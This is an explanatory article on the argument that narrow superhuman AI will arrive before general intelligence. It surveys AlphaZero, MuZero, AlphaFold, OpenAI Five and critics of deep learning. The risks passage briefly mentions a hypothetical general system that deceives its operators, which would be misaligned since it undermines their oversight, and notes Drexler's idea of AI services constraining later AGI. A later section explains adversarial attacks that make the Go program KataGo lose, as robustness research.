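# Deep learning, reinforcement learning and general intelligence: the argument that narrow superhuman systems will arrive first

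## What the argument claims

Deep learning and reinforcement learning are the two methods behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI). In the late 2010s, several writers argued that these methods give a machine skill in one domain at a time. They concluded that companies would build and sell machines that outperform people at single jobs, such as driving, before anyone built a machine with the general intelligence of a person.

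A narrow AI system is one that engineers build or train for one task or a closely bounded family of tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability of a machine to do, or learn to do, nearly every cognitive task at least as well as a capable human. In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) offers a practical sign of narrowness, which is that somebody usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system after even a small change in the task or its setting before it performs well again. Ben Goertzel, who helped bring the term AGI into common use, writes that every AI system in practical use was clearly narrow "until very recently". That history explains much of the argument's appeal.

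### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Current methods learn one domain at a time. A program that has mastered the board game Go cannot drive, and teaching it to drive means starting more or less afresh.
2. Within a single domain, the same methods can carry a system past the best humans.
3. Customers pay for finished jobs, such as a ride to the airport. A machine that does nine tenths of the job still needs a person beside it, so investors put their money into single domains where the whole job looks achievable.
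4. Therefore narrow superhuman systems will come first, and general intelligence later, if at all.

Driving is the usual example because it is one recognisable job with an enormous market and a human standard to measure against. It also shows how loosely people use the word "superhuman". Strictly, a superhuman system is better than the best humans at a stated task, but people often apply the word to a car that is only safer than the average human driver.

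The conclusion does not follow from the first three steps alone. They give reasons to think that narrow systems are possible and that somebody will fund them, but they do not establish how long general intelligence will take. The argument must also assume that no quicker route to general intelligence exists, and this assumption is often left implicit in premise 1. Premise 1 can be read weakly, as saying that researchers have mostly trained their systems on one domain at a time, or strongly, as saying that the methods themselves are limited. Only the strong reading gives any reason to think general intelligence is far off, and choosing between the readings requires some understanding of how the methods work.

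### The methods

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, passes them through layers of simple arithmetic, and outputs an answer, such as the probability that the image shows a cyclist. Deep learning is the use of networks with many layers. Training begins with random weights and a loss, a single number L that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a collection of examples. The training program uses calculus to find the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the weights together, ∇L(θ) for the list of slopes and η for the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent, and a training program may repeat it millions of times.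 It lowers the loss on the examples, and usually on new cases that resemble them, but it isn't guaranteed to do so on cases that don't. The training distribution is the range of situations that the data cover, and much of the dispute over premise 1 is about what a network does outside it.

Reinforcement learning trains a system with a score instead of a stock of right answers. The system, or agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a reward, a number its designers have chosen to represent success, such as +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. Over many attempts, often in a simulator, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy π, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ is a number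 between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Modern systems usually combine reinforcement learning with deep learning by representing the policy as a neural network and adjusting it with a form of gradient descent. Designers of a driving agent might reward progress along the route and penalise collisions and hard braking. Premise 1 looks most natural in cases like this, because such a reward carries no information about how to translate a contract.

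A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, the network processes a vast body of writing and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual next token. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the network again. Developers then train the model further, partly by reinforcement learning, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Formally, this system has one training task, but writing deals with law, cookery, chemistry and computer code, and a network that predicts all of it well has to learn something of each. Language models fit premise 1 badly because the one task they learn covers a great many domains.

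### Three claims that can come apart

The argument contains three claims, and people who accept or reject it are often talking about different ones. The existence claim is that some narrow superhuman system will exist before general intelligence does. The commercial claim is that narrow superhuman systems will be profitable and widely used before general systems are. The limits claim is that deep learning and reinforcement learning cannot reach general intelligence without a new idea. Each claim could be true even if the other two are false.

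The existence claim requires only that some narrow superhuman system arrive before general intelligence. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess and other board games better than any human, meets that requirement. The claim would hold even if programs of that kind never earned much, systems able to do many jobs won the paying customers, and larger versions of those systems grew into general intelligence without any new ideas.

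The commercial claim needs a more fanciful example. A laboratory could build a general intelligence out of deep learning before any machine had beaten the best humans at anything, then find that it cost more per hour than the workers it could replace. The laboratory could use it to design cheap specialists, including a driving program, which would fill the market years before the general system became profitable. Narrow systems would then win commercially even though general intelligence existed first and the methods had no limit. A milder combination is easy to find in practice. The title of the essay *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better* shows that a person can expect general intelligence soon and still favour narrow systems.

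The limits claim could be true even if general intelligence had come first. If deep learning lacks some essential ingredient, and a researcher had stumbled on it in 1960, before any superhuman game program existed, general intelligence could have been developed and sold first. Deep learning and reinforcement learning alone would still be unable to produce it.

The term "general systems" in the commercial claim is also ambiguous. If it means machines with general intelligence, narrow products have had decades to succeed first. If it means any systems that do many unrelated jobs, narrow products have to get ahead of today's chatbots, which is much harder. An investor in a driving company has to worry about this second kind of competition.

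### General-purpose systems and general intelligence

A general-purpose system is one trained system that performs many unrelated tasks without being rebuilt for each. Today's large language models are examples. General intelligence requires quality as well as range. *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues from Google DeepMind, shows the difference in a grid. One axis is performance, which compares a system with people at a given task. The other is generality, with one column for narrow systems (a "clearly scoped task or set of tasks") and one for general systems (a wide range of non-physical tasks, including abilities such as learning new skills). The entries below are the paper's examples as of January 2024.

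| Performance | Threshold | Narrow | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | people doing small tasks through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, detectors of abusive text | not yet achieved |
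| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | the grammar checker Grammarly, the image generator Dall-E 2 | not yet achieved |
| 4: Virtuoso | at least the 99th percentile | the chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, the chess program Stockfish | not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

Above the first level, the percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question, so a system that writes English is compared only with people who can read and write it. AlphaFold is in the bottom row for a single task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, which it does better than the world's top scientists. The chatbots were in the general column but only at its first level, so they were general-purpose but not generally intelligent. General intelligence, in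 the sense of matching a capable human, corresponds roughly to "Competent AGI", the level that Morris and colleagues think best fits many older ideas of AGI.

The bottom row also settles the existence claim. AlphaZero dates from 2018 at the latest. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the best language models then available were already AGIs, because generality is what counts. Even on their generous view, a narrow superhuman system came first. Morris and colleagues reject that view because a model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, has generality without enough performance.

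A car at "Level 5" of the motor industry's scale, able to travel on any road at any time without human help, would probably be a narrow system at level 4 or 5 of the grid. A car that is only safer than the average driver would be closer to "Competent", three levels below superhuman. The general column leaves out physical tasks. Morris and colleagues treat the ability to do them as adding to a system's generality but not as a requirement for AGI, so by their definition a machine could have general intelligence and be unable to drive.

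"Levels of AGI" notes that general systems develop unevenly, and that one at a low level overall may reach a higher level on some tasks. A general system could therefore be superhuman at a particular task, and its success there would not be evidence that narrow systems will arrive first. The paper also suggests that either an "Expert" narrow system or an "Emerging" general one would likely be good enough to serve as a consultant, which a person calls on for substantial help such as summarising a set of documents. If so, a narrow system may need to be two levels better than a general one to do the same work, which would weaken the commercial argument for narrow systems.

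The two columns are crude, though. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead set out several levels of generality. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, lists five levels, based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "Broad" column between the other two, for systems that handle diverse and complex tasks across multiple domains. Language models fit this column rather well. Goertzel, however, calls the models of 2023 narrow AIs because they stay within the kinds of task that people have already recorded on the internet, though he considers their narrowness broader than any individual human mind.

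ChatGPT's commercial success counts in favour of narrow systems if ChatGPT is labelled narrow, but against them if it is labelled an early general system, so the choice of label can settle the argument before any evidence is considered. The term "general-purpose" avoids this problem because it describes what one system can do without being rebuilt and implies nothing about how far its abilities reach. Placing a current model at an exact level still takes judgement, because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks a system must pass, or how many. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their framework, finds that existing tests do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

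### Who has argued it, and why the order matters

The full argument combines parts supplied by each of its best-known advocates. The writer Sarah Constantin argued in 2017 that larger deep learning systems would not reach human-level cognition without a conceptual breakthrough. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), treated driving as a lower bound on human-level intelligence and inferred that AGI would take at least as long as the self-driving car. Drexler, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), expected high-level AI services, each focused on particular tasks, to arrive before any AGI agent. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), the economist said that most of the value of tools comes from specific tools and little from the most general ones, and that he saw no reason for intelligence to differ.

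The order in which these systems arrive matters to forecasters and investors. If driverless cars must come before general intelligence, every delay to them is evidence that AGI is further away. Otherwise, the delays show little except that driving is hard. Investors who believe the commercial claim back a company that masters one job, but those who expect general models to take over that company's market back a developer of general models instead.

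The order also affects which risks come first. At every narrow level, and at the general levels below "Expert", Morris and colleagues expect risks to come mostly from what people do with AI, accidentally or deliberately. "Expert AGI" would probably bring economic disruption as machines become able to replace workers in more and more industries. They associate the most extreme fears, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal, with the top two general levels. A long period of narrow systems would give governments time to deal with misuse and accidents before they faced those problems, whereas rapid progress through the general levels could outpace regulation and diplomacy. Drexler thought specialised services could also help directly if they came first, because AI-based security services could safely constrain later AGI agents, even superintelligent ones.

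## How deep learning and reinforcement learning reach superhuman skill in one domain

Premise 2 of the argument is that current methods can make a system better than the best humans in a single domain. It has more evidence behind it than any other part of the argument, much of it from a few programs that DeepMind and OpenAI built between 2015 and 2020. The developers gave each program one number to optimise, and the way they defined it helps explain both how the programs became so strong and where their skill ends.

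### The two objectives

In supervised learning, every training example comes with its right answer, and training minimises the average loss over the examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

N is the number of examples, xᵢ is the i-th input (such as a photograph) and yᵢ is its right answer (such as "cyclist"). The network with weights θ is f_θ, so f_θ(xᵢ) is its answer to the i-th input. The function ℓ measures how wrong that answer is, and Σᵢ sums this over all the examples. If the examples are a fair sample of the training distribution, L(θ) estimates how wrong the network will be, on average, on new cases from the same distribution.

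The training loss is a sum over the supplied examples, so two networks that agree on all of them have the same loss, even if one gives absurd answers to everything else. *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (Świechowski, 2022) explains a trained network's success on new inputs by their activating the network in much the same way as training examples do. That similarity is little help with an input that resembles nothing in the training data.

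Writing out where each reward comes from gives the reinforcement learning objective in a fuller form:

J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here sₜ is the state of the environment at step t, aₜ is the action the policy π picks in that state, and r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for that action. The discount γ can be mild. At 0.997, the value DeepMind used for Atari video games, a reward 1,000 steps away still counts for about 5% of an immediate one. In a board game the only reward comes at the end and γ is 1. E is the average over everything left to chance, including how the environment responds, where P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each next state given the present state and action.

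J therefore depends on P and r as well as on the policy. Changing the rules of a game changes P, and changing the scoring changes r. Either change creates a new problem, and a policy that was best for the old problem may perform poorly on the new one.

Neither formula limits a network to human skill. The limit appears when people supply the right answers, because a network that copies those answers perfectly is only as good as the people who gave them. The history of computer Go shows how much this limit matters.

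### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. DeepMind's original AlphaGo used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who would win. According to Quanta Magazine (2017), the developers first trained it to imitate 100,000 games by top amateurs, then had it play against itself and learn from the results. One version beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger one beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016.

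*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in October 2017, described AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games. It began with random moves. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100–0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The team also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training. After 40 days and 29 million games, a larger AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against the strongest professionals.

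AlphaZero applies nearly the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. A single network takes in a board position s and produces two outputs, (p, v) = f_θ(s). The first, p, is a list of probabilities, where pₐ is the network's estimate of the probability that move a is the one to play. The second, v, estimates the game's result on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win). At the start of training, the network's weights θ are random, so neither output is useful.

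Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations through repeated simulations from the current position. At every position on the way, the program picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. U is a bonus proportional to pₐ/(1 + N), where N is the number of earlier simulations that took the move. It therefore favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the search, the network evaluates it, and the program uses the resulting v to update Q for every move that led there.

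AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move during training. The share of simulations that begin with each move gives a second list of probabilities, π, which is usually much better than the network's own list, p. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 0.05, but the positions that follow it turn out well. More and more simulations will then try the sacrifice, and if 600 of the 800 do, its probability in π is 0.75.

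AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides according to π until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result z: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Every position from the game becomes a training example with two right answers, π for the moves and z for the result. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error in the predicted result. The second is −Σₐ πₐ log pₐ, which is smallest when p equals π. The third is a small constant c times the sum of the squares of all the weights, which makes the network less likely to fit its examples with extreme weights. The updated network then guides the next searches, which produce better games and examples. The algorithm in effect turns a reinforcement learning problem into a long series of supervised ones, with right answers that come from its own search and from the rules.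 Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, note that the slight improvements from each round accumulate.

Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength comes from search. Its network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, while the full program, with search, had a rating of 5,185. A 200-point lead on the Elo scale means winning about 75% of games.

DeepMind published preliminary results for AlphaZero in 2017 and final ones in December 2018. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), the 2018 paper, reported longer matches under tournament-style time limits. The number of self-play games below comes from the 2017 training runs, and the 2018 run for Go was much longer.

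| Game | Self-play games (2017) | Training time (2017) | Training time (2018) | Final match result (2018) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 12 hours | won 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | 13 days | won 61% of games against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |

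AlphaZero's opponents in these matches were all programs, so the case for calling it superhuman depends on those programs being better than people. Chess engines had been stronger than human champions for two decades, shogi engines had recently overtaken human champions too, and AlphaGo Zero had easily defeated the program that beat Lee. In chess, AlphaZero also beat a newer version of Stockfish and a version with a strong library of openings. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million.

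A person who plays ten games a day for fifty years plays about 180,000 games. AlphaZero's chess training used about 240 times as many, and its 2017 Go training about 115 times as many. People also learn from books and teachers, so the comparison doesn't measure learning speed alone, but AlphaZero needed far more play than any grandmaster. Its training times were short because 5,000 specialised chips generated games in parallel. A single chip would have taken about five years to generate the games for the nine-hour chess run.

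*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that a system can be both general and strong. That is true of the algorithm, which needed almost no adjustment between games, but not of the trained networks, because DeepMind trained a separate one for each game, starting from random weights. AlphaZero therefore supports the weak reading of premise 1, that researchers have trained systems on one domain at a time. It gives much less support to the strong reading, since the same method worked in every game DeepMind applied it to.

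### MuZero and the missing rulebook

AlphaZero needs a perfect simulator of the game's rules. Its search uses the simulator to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. Few problems outside games come with such a simulator. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaces the simulator inside the search with a model learned from experience.

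MuZero's model has three parts. A representation function h turns what the program observes, such as the recent frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state, s⁰. A dynamics function g takes the previous hidden state and a possible action and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). A prediction function f then estimates the policy and value from that state, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ), as AlphaZero's network does from a board position. MuZero can therefore search many moves ahead without running the game. The hidden state need not resemble a board or screen, because the model is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves.

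MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. The same algorithm, again trained separately for each game, set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari games and beat the previous best program on 42 of them. In Go, MuZero kept improving with up to a hundred times more search time than it had in training. In Atari, the benefit levelled off at about 100 simulations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there.

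MuZero still needed a real game to play, a reward after each action and a list of the legal moves in the actual position. It also needed 20 billion frames of practice for each Atari game, which is more than ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A version that needed less practice used 200 million frames, about 39 days of play, and reached a median score just over seven times that of human testers. A program that learns the rules by playing is still poorly suited to work in which early mistakes do serious damage.

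The first version also assumed that each action had one predictable result, and it did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. Researchers have since relaxed some of these limits. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) lists successors that plan in environments that involve chance, that learn Atari games from limited data, and that control how much data a video-compression program uses for each frame.

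### AlphaFold, the supervised counterpart

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, and its shape largely determines what it does. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind completed in 2020, predicts protein shapes and is the leading example of supervised learning reaching superhuman skill.

Its training examples came mostly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where biologists have deposited experimentally determined structures since 1971. The archive held about 170,000 structures by then. For each protein, the network receives the amino acid sequence and a set of related sequences from other organisms. The related sequences help because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together are often close to each other in the folded protein. The network outputs the coordinates of the protein's atoms and an estimate of how reliable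 each part of the prediction is. The loss mainly measures the distance between the predicted and measured positions. DeepMind enlarged the training set by having the network predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and training it on the high-confidence parts of those predictions.

In 2020 AlphaFold competed in CASP14, the fourteenth round of a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have found but not yet published. The main score runs from 0 to 100 and roughly measures the percentage of amino acids that are close to their true positions. AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and the organisers treat about 90 as comparable with a laboratory result. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

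Like the network that imitated Go experts, AlphaFold learned from correct answers that people supplied, but its answers were experimental measurements of protein structures rather than human judgements. No biologist can work out the coordinates of a protein's atoms by reading a long amino acid sequence, so reproducing the measured structures accurately already exceeded unaided human skill. The accuracy of the experiments limited how accurate AlphaFold could become.

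Later versions widened the task. AlphaFold-Multimer (2021) predicts how several protein chains fit together, and AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA, metal ions and small molecules such as drugs. For AlphaFold 3, DeepMind trained on structures of these combinations and redesigned part of the network to start from randomly placed atoms and move them step by step into a plausible arrangement. It still mostly predicts static shapes, although real molecules move.

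### What the successes have in common

Each of these systems had a score that a computer could calculate and that matched what its makers wanted. The only goal in chess is to win, and a structural biologist cares almost entirely about how far each predicted atom is from its measured position. Most jobs have no such score. A good taxi ride, for example, is safe, quick, legal and comfortable, and somebody has to decide how much of one quality to give up for another.

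They also had an enormous amount of experience. The game-playing systems got it from simulators that could run millions of matches at little cost and without harming anyone, and AlphaFold got it from half a century of careful laboratory work recorded in a standard format. Finally, the problem stayed the same between training and use. The rules of chess did not change, and new proteins follow the same chemistry as known ones.

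These successes don't show that the conditions are necessary, since researchers chose the problems partly because they met them. Still, later achievements fit the pattern. AlphaTensor (2022) used an AlphaZero-style search to find faster ways of multiplying grids of numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. AlphaProof (2024) solved three problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad by searching for proofs that a computer could verify. Premise 2 is sound for domains like these, but anyone who applies it to a messier job has to show what will replace the score, the simulator or the fixed rules.

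### Where the skill stops

Some of the boundaries are built into the network's inputs and outputs. AlphaZero's chess network takes in an 8-by-8 board and has outputs for 4,672 possible moves. The shogi network has 11,259 outputs and takes in a 9-by-9 board, which would not fit into the chess network. The Go network has 362 outputs. Rule changes can also alter which positions are good without changing the board. When DeepMind and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik studied nine variants of chess in 2020, including one without castling, the team trained AlphaZero anew for each. A human grandmaster would start playing the variant at once, and probably rather well. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) acknowledged in *AlphaZero* that systems with very high skill often fail "when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

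In Dota 2, two teams of five players control characters and fight to destroy each other's base. Each player sees only part of the map, and a game typically lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a program that made about 20,000 decisions per game, choosing from thousands of possible actions each time. It trained for ten months, playing 80% of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones. Wins came too rarely and too late to guide its learning on their own, so the designers also rewarded intermediate achievements such as collecting resources.

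In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and the program won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Excluding the 3,140 games its opponents abandoned, it won about 99%.

These victories came in a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI Five supported 17 of the 117 heroes, and the designers removed a few items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written scripts, rather than the network, made some decisions, such as the order in which heroes bought equipment. No two players in a match use the same hero, so 17 heroes allow about 19,000 different groups of ten, while 117 allow about 89 trillion. The count exaggerates the difference because many of those groups would play alike, but the champions had still trained for a far more varied game than the one they played against OpenAI Five.

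The rules of Dota 2 also changed during training, as the game's publisher released new versions. Retraining from scratch after each change would have been too expensive, so the engineers altered the network to fit the new game while preserving what it had already learned, then trained it further. They called this surgery and performed it more than twenty times, including for changes to their own code and the network's design. One new version of the game arrived eight days before the match with OG. OpenAI Five shows that the rules can change, provided engineers adapt the system each time.

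A system can have surprising weaknesses even within the domain where it is superhuman. KataGo is a freely available Go program that trains much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. It could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect the weights.

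The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a simple rule against premature passing stopped the attack completely. The next adversary exploited a deeper flaw by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture. Even with enough search to be clearly superhuman, KataGo lost 97% of games to this adversary. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

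The adversary played Go so badly that it lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team studied its games, learned the trick and used it without computer help to win more than 90% of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He even won after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two of their own. For the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. New attackers beat all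 three defences. The table gives the main win rates for the original network and the first two defences. A "visit" is roughly one simulation in the tree search, and Tseng's team estimates that the December 2023 version of KataGo is superhuman with 64 or more visits per move.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | ring | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
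| 2022, no defence | ring | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | adapted ring | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | adapted ring | 100,000 | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues |
| December 2023, more of the same training | trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| December 2023, more of the same training | adapted ring | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
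| May 2024, more of the same training | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| nine rounds of attack and defence | ring, from a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences almost always stopped attacks that KataGo had already been exposed to, and new attackers usually won less often when KataGo searched more deeply. But training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim. Go should also be one of the easier domains in which to build a dependable system, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the program already plays far above human level.

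KataGo remains superhuman in the ordinary sense, because it beats the best professionals at normal Go. Its average performance turned out to be a poor predictor of its worst performance. This hardly matters for a game program, but Wang and colleagues point out that a similar failure in an autonomous vehicle could have dire consequences. A driving company therefore cannot infer from good average performance that its system has no such weaknesses, even though few road users are looking for them.

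The most likely cause is the training method. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, which suggests that the type of network was not the cause, and Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program whose only opponent plays the same way it does may seldom reach positions that expose its errors, so it can keep winning without correcting them. KataGo trained on a huge number of games, but they had too little variety. Even after its developer added ring positions, it did not reliably learn a pattern that amateurs pick up easily.

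## The case that these methods do not produce general intelligence

Critics of deep learning argue that it does not produce general intelligence because a network becomes good at the situations in its training data without learning the ideas it would need to handle others. They therefore think failures like KataGo's are normal.

### Rules, concepts and causes

One of the clearest demonstrations comes from small experiments that Marcus ran in 1997 and describes in *Deep Learning* (2018). He trained simple networks on the identity function, f(x) = x, where the network has to reproduce the number it is given. The numbers were in binary, with one digit per input, and the training data contained only even numbers. The networks then reproduced some even numbers that were not in the training data, such as 14, but failed on all odd numbers, so that a network given 15 would output 14.

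The network made this mistake because every training example was an even number, which ends in 0 in binary. The correct last digit was therefore always 0, and the network could minimize the loss without connecting that output to the last input. A person who saw the examples would infer that the rule was to copy the number. Adding units or layers didn't help. Marcus distinguished interpolation (filling gaps between training examples) from extrapolation (going beyond them) and argued that deep learning had no general solution to extrapolation.

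He found the same weakness in much larger systems. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. Researchers at the company Vicarious took a network that had mastered the game and found that it failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. When Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading comprehension test, the average accuracy of sixteen networks fell from 75% to 36%.

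Sarah Constantin's 2017 essay gave a reason to think that more data would not fix this. She distinguished a percept, which is a cluster of similar data points, from a concept, which stays the same when the data are recorded differently. "All men are mortal" stays true when a 128-by-128-pixel camera replaces a 64-by-64 one, even though every picture of a man becomes a different list of numbers. Reasoning with such statements requires predicate logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists". Constantin argued that nobody knew how to assign probabilities to these statements consistently, or how to make a neural network do so, since a neural network is a simplified probabilistic model. She concluded that if general intelligence came within a hundred years or so, it would come through a conceptual breakthrough.

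The weak step is the assumption that if nobody knows how to build something, training will not find it. AlphaZero's network learned to recognise a well-placed knight without anyone telling it what one looks like. Constantin anticipated this reply and was sceptical. She thought networks did well on images partly because their designers already understood a good deal about how images work, and nobody had a comparable understanding of concepts. She did allow that neural networks might be a special case in which the problem was easier.

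*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argues that these methods lack model-building. A pattern-recognition system predicts a label or a score, while a causal model can also be used to explain why something happened and what would have happened otherwise. A child watching an expert play an unfamiliar video game assumes that the figure on the screen is pursuing some things and avoiding others, and so quickly works out which objects are good and which are dangerous. Infants also expect objects to be solid and not to vanish. Children build on these early assumptions by recombining things they know and using past learning to learn new things faster.

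Critics of deep learning often cite the weaknesses that Lake and colleagues described, but Lake and colleagues did not conclude that these methods would never produce general intelligence. They expected later neural networks to gain the missing abilities, either because engineers would build in more structure or because the networks would learn it from related tasks.

### How the early predictions fared

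Some of Marcus's statements have proved wrong. He wrote that deep learning lacked a mechanism for learning an abstraction from a verbal definition, such as that of a "schmister", a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. Today's language models apply a definition like that as soon as a user types it. He also thought that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions, such as whether a polyester shirt would make a salad, but language models now answer them easily. He suggested that the field might be approaching a wall, but progress did not stall when he expected.

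He proposed several challenges that no ordinary training set could cover, so his claims are easier to check than those of most critics. One was a set of science questions for 13-year-olds that required inference as well as recall. Models have gone far past that level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Another was a system that learned many games and carried knowledge from each to the next. Models now play unfamiliar games well, but this doesn't show that playing one game makes them better at another. He also wanted a robot that could put up a tent or assemble a shelf from instructions, and success at proofs and video games isn't evidence about whether a robot could do this.

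Marcus's warning about reliability has held up better. He wrote that deep learning systems handle a large part of a domain well but are still "easily fooled". KataGo's defeats four years later fit that description closely.

The mathematics also bears on Constantin's argument. Proofs are full of "for all" and "there exists", so a model that proves an open conjecture can handle general statements, whatever form they take inside its weights. Her main prediction is harder to judge. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from the same year as her essay. She counted backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the slopes for gradient descent, as a major advance, and the convolutional networks that process images as a minor one. If the transformer is as big an advance as backpropagation, she can be said to have been right, and the breakthrough has already happened.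 If it is only as big as convolutional networks, scaling has gone much further without a breakthrough than she expected.

### Whether narrow success is a step towards general intelligence

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argues against the common inference that each result like AlphaZero's brings general intelligence closer. She takes the point from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whose brother Stuart compared such claims to treating a monkey's first climb up a tree as progress towards the moon.

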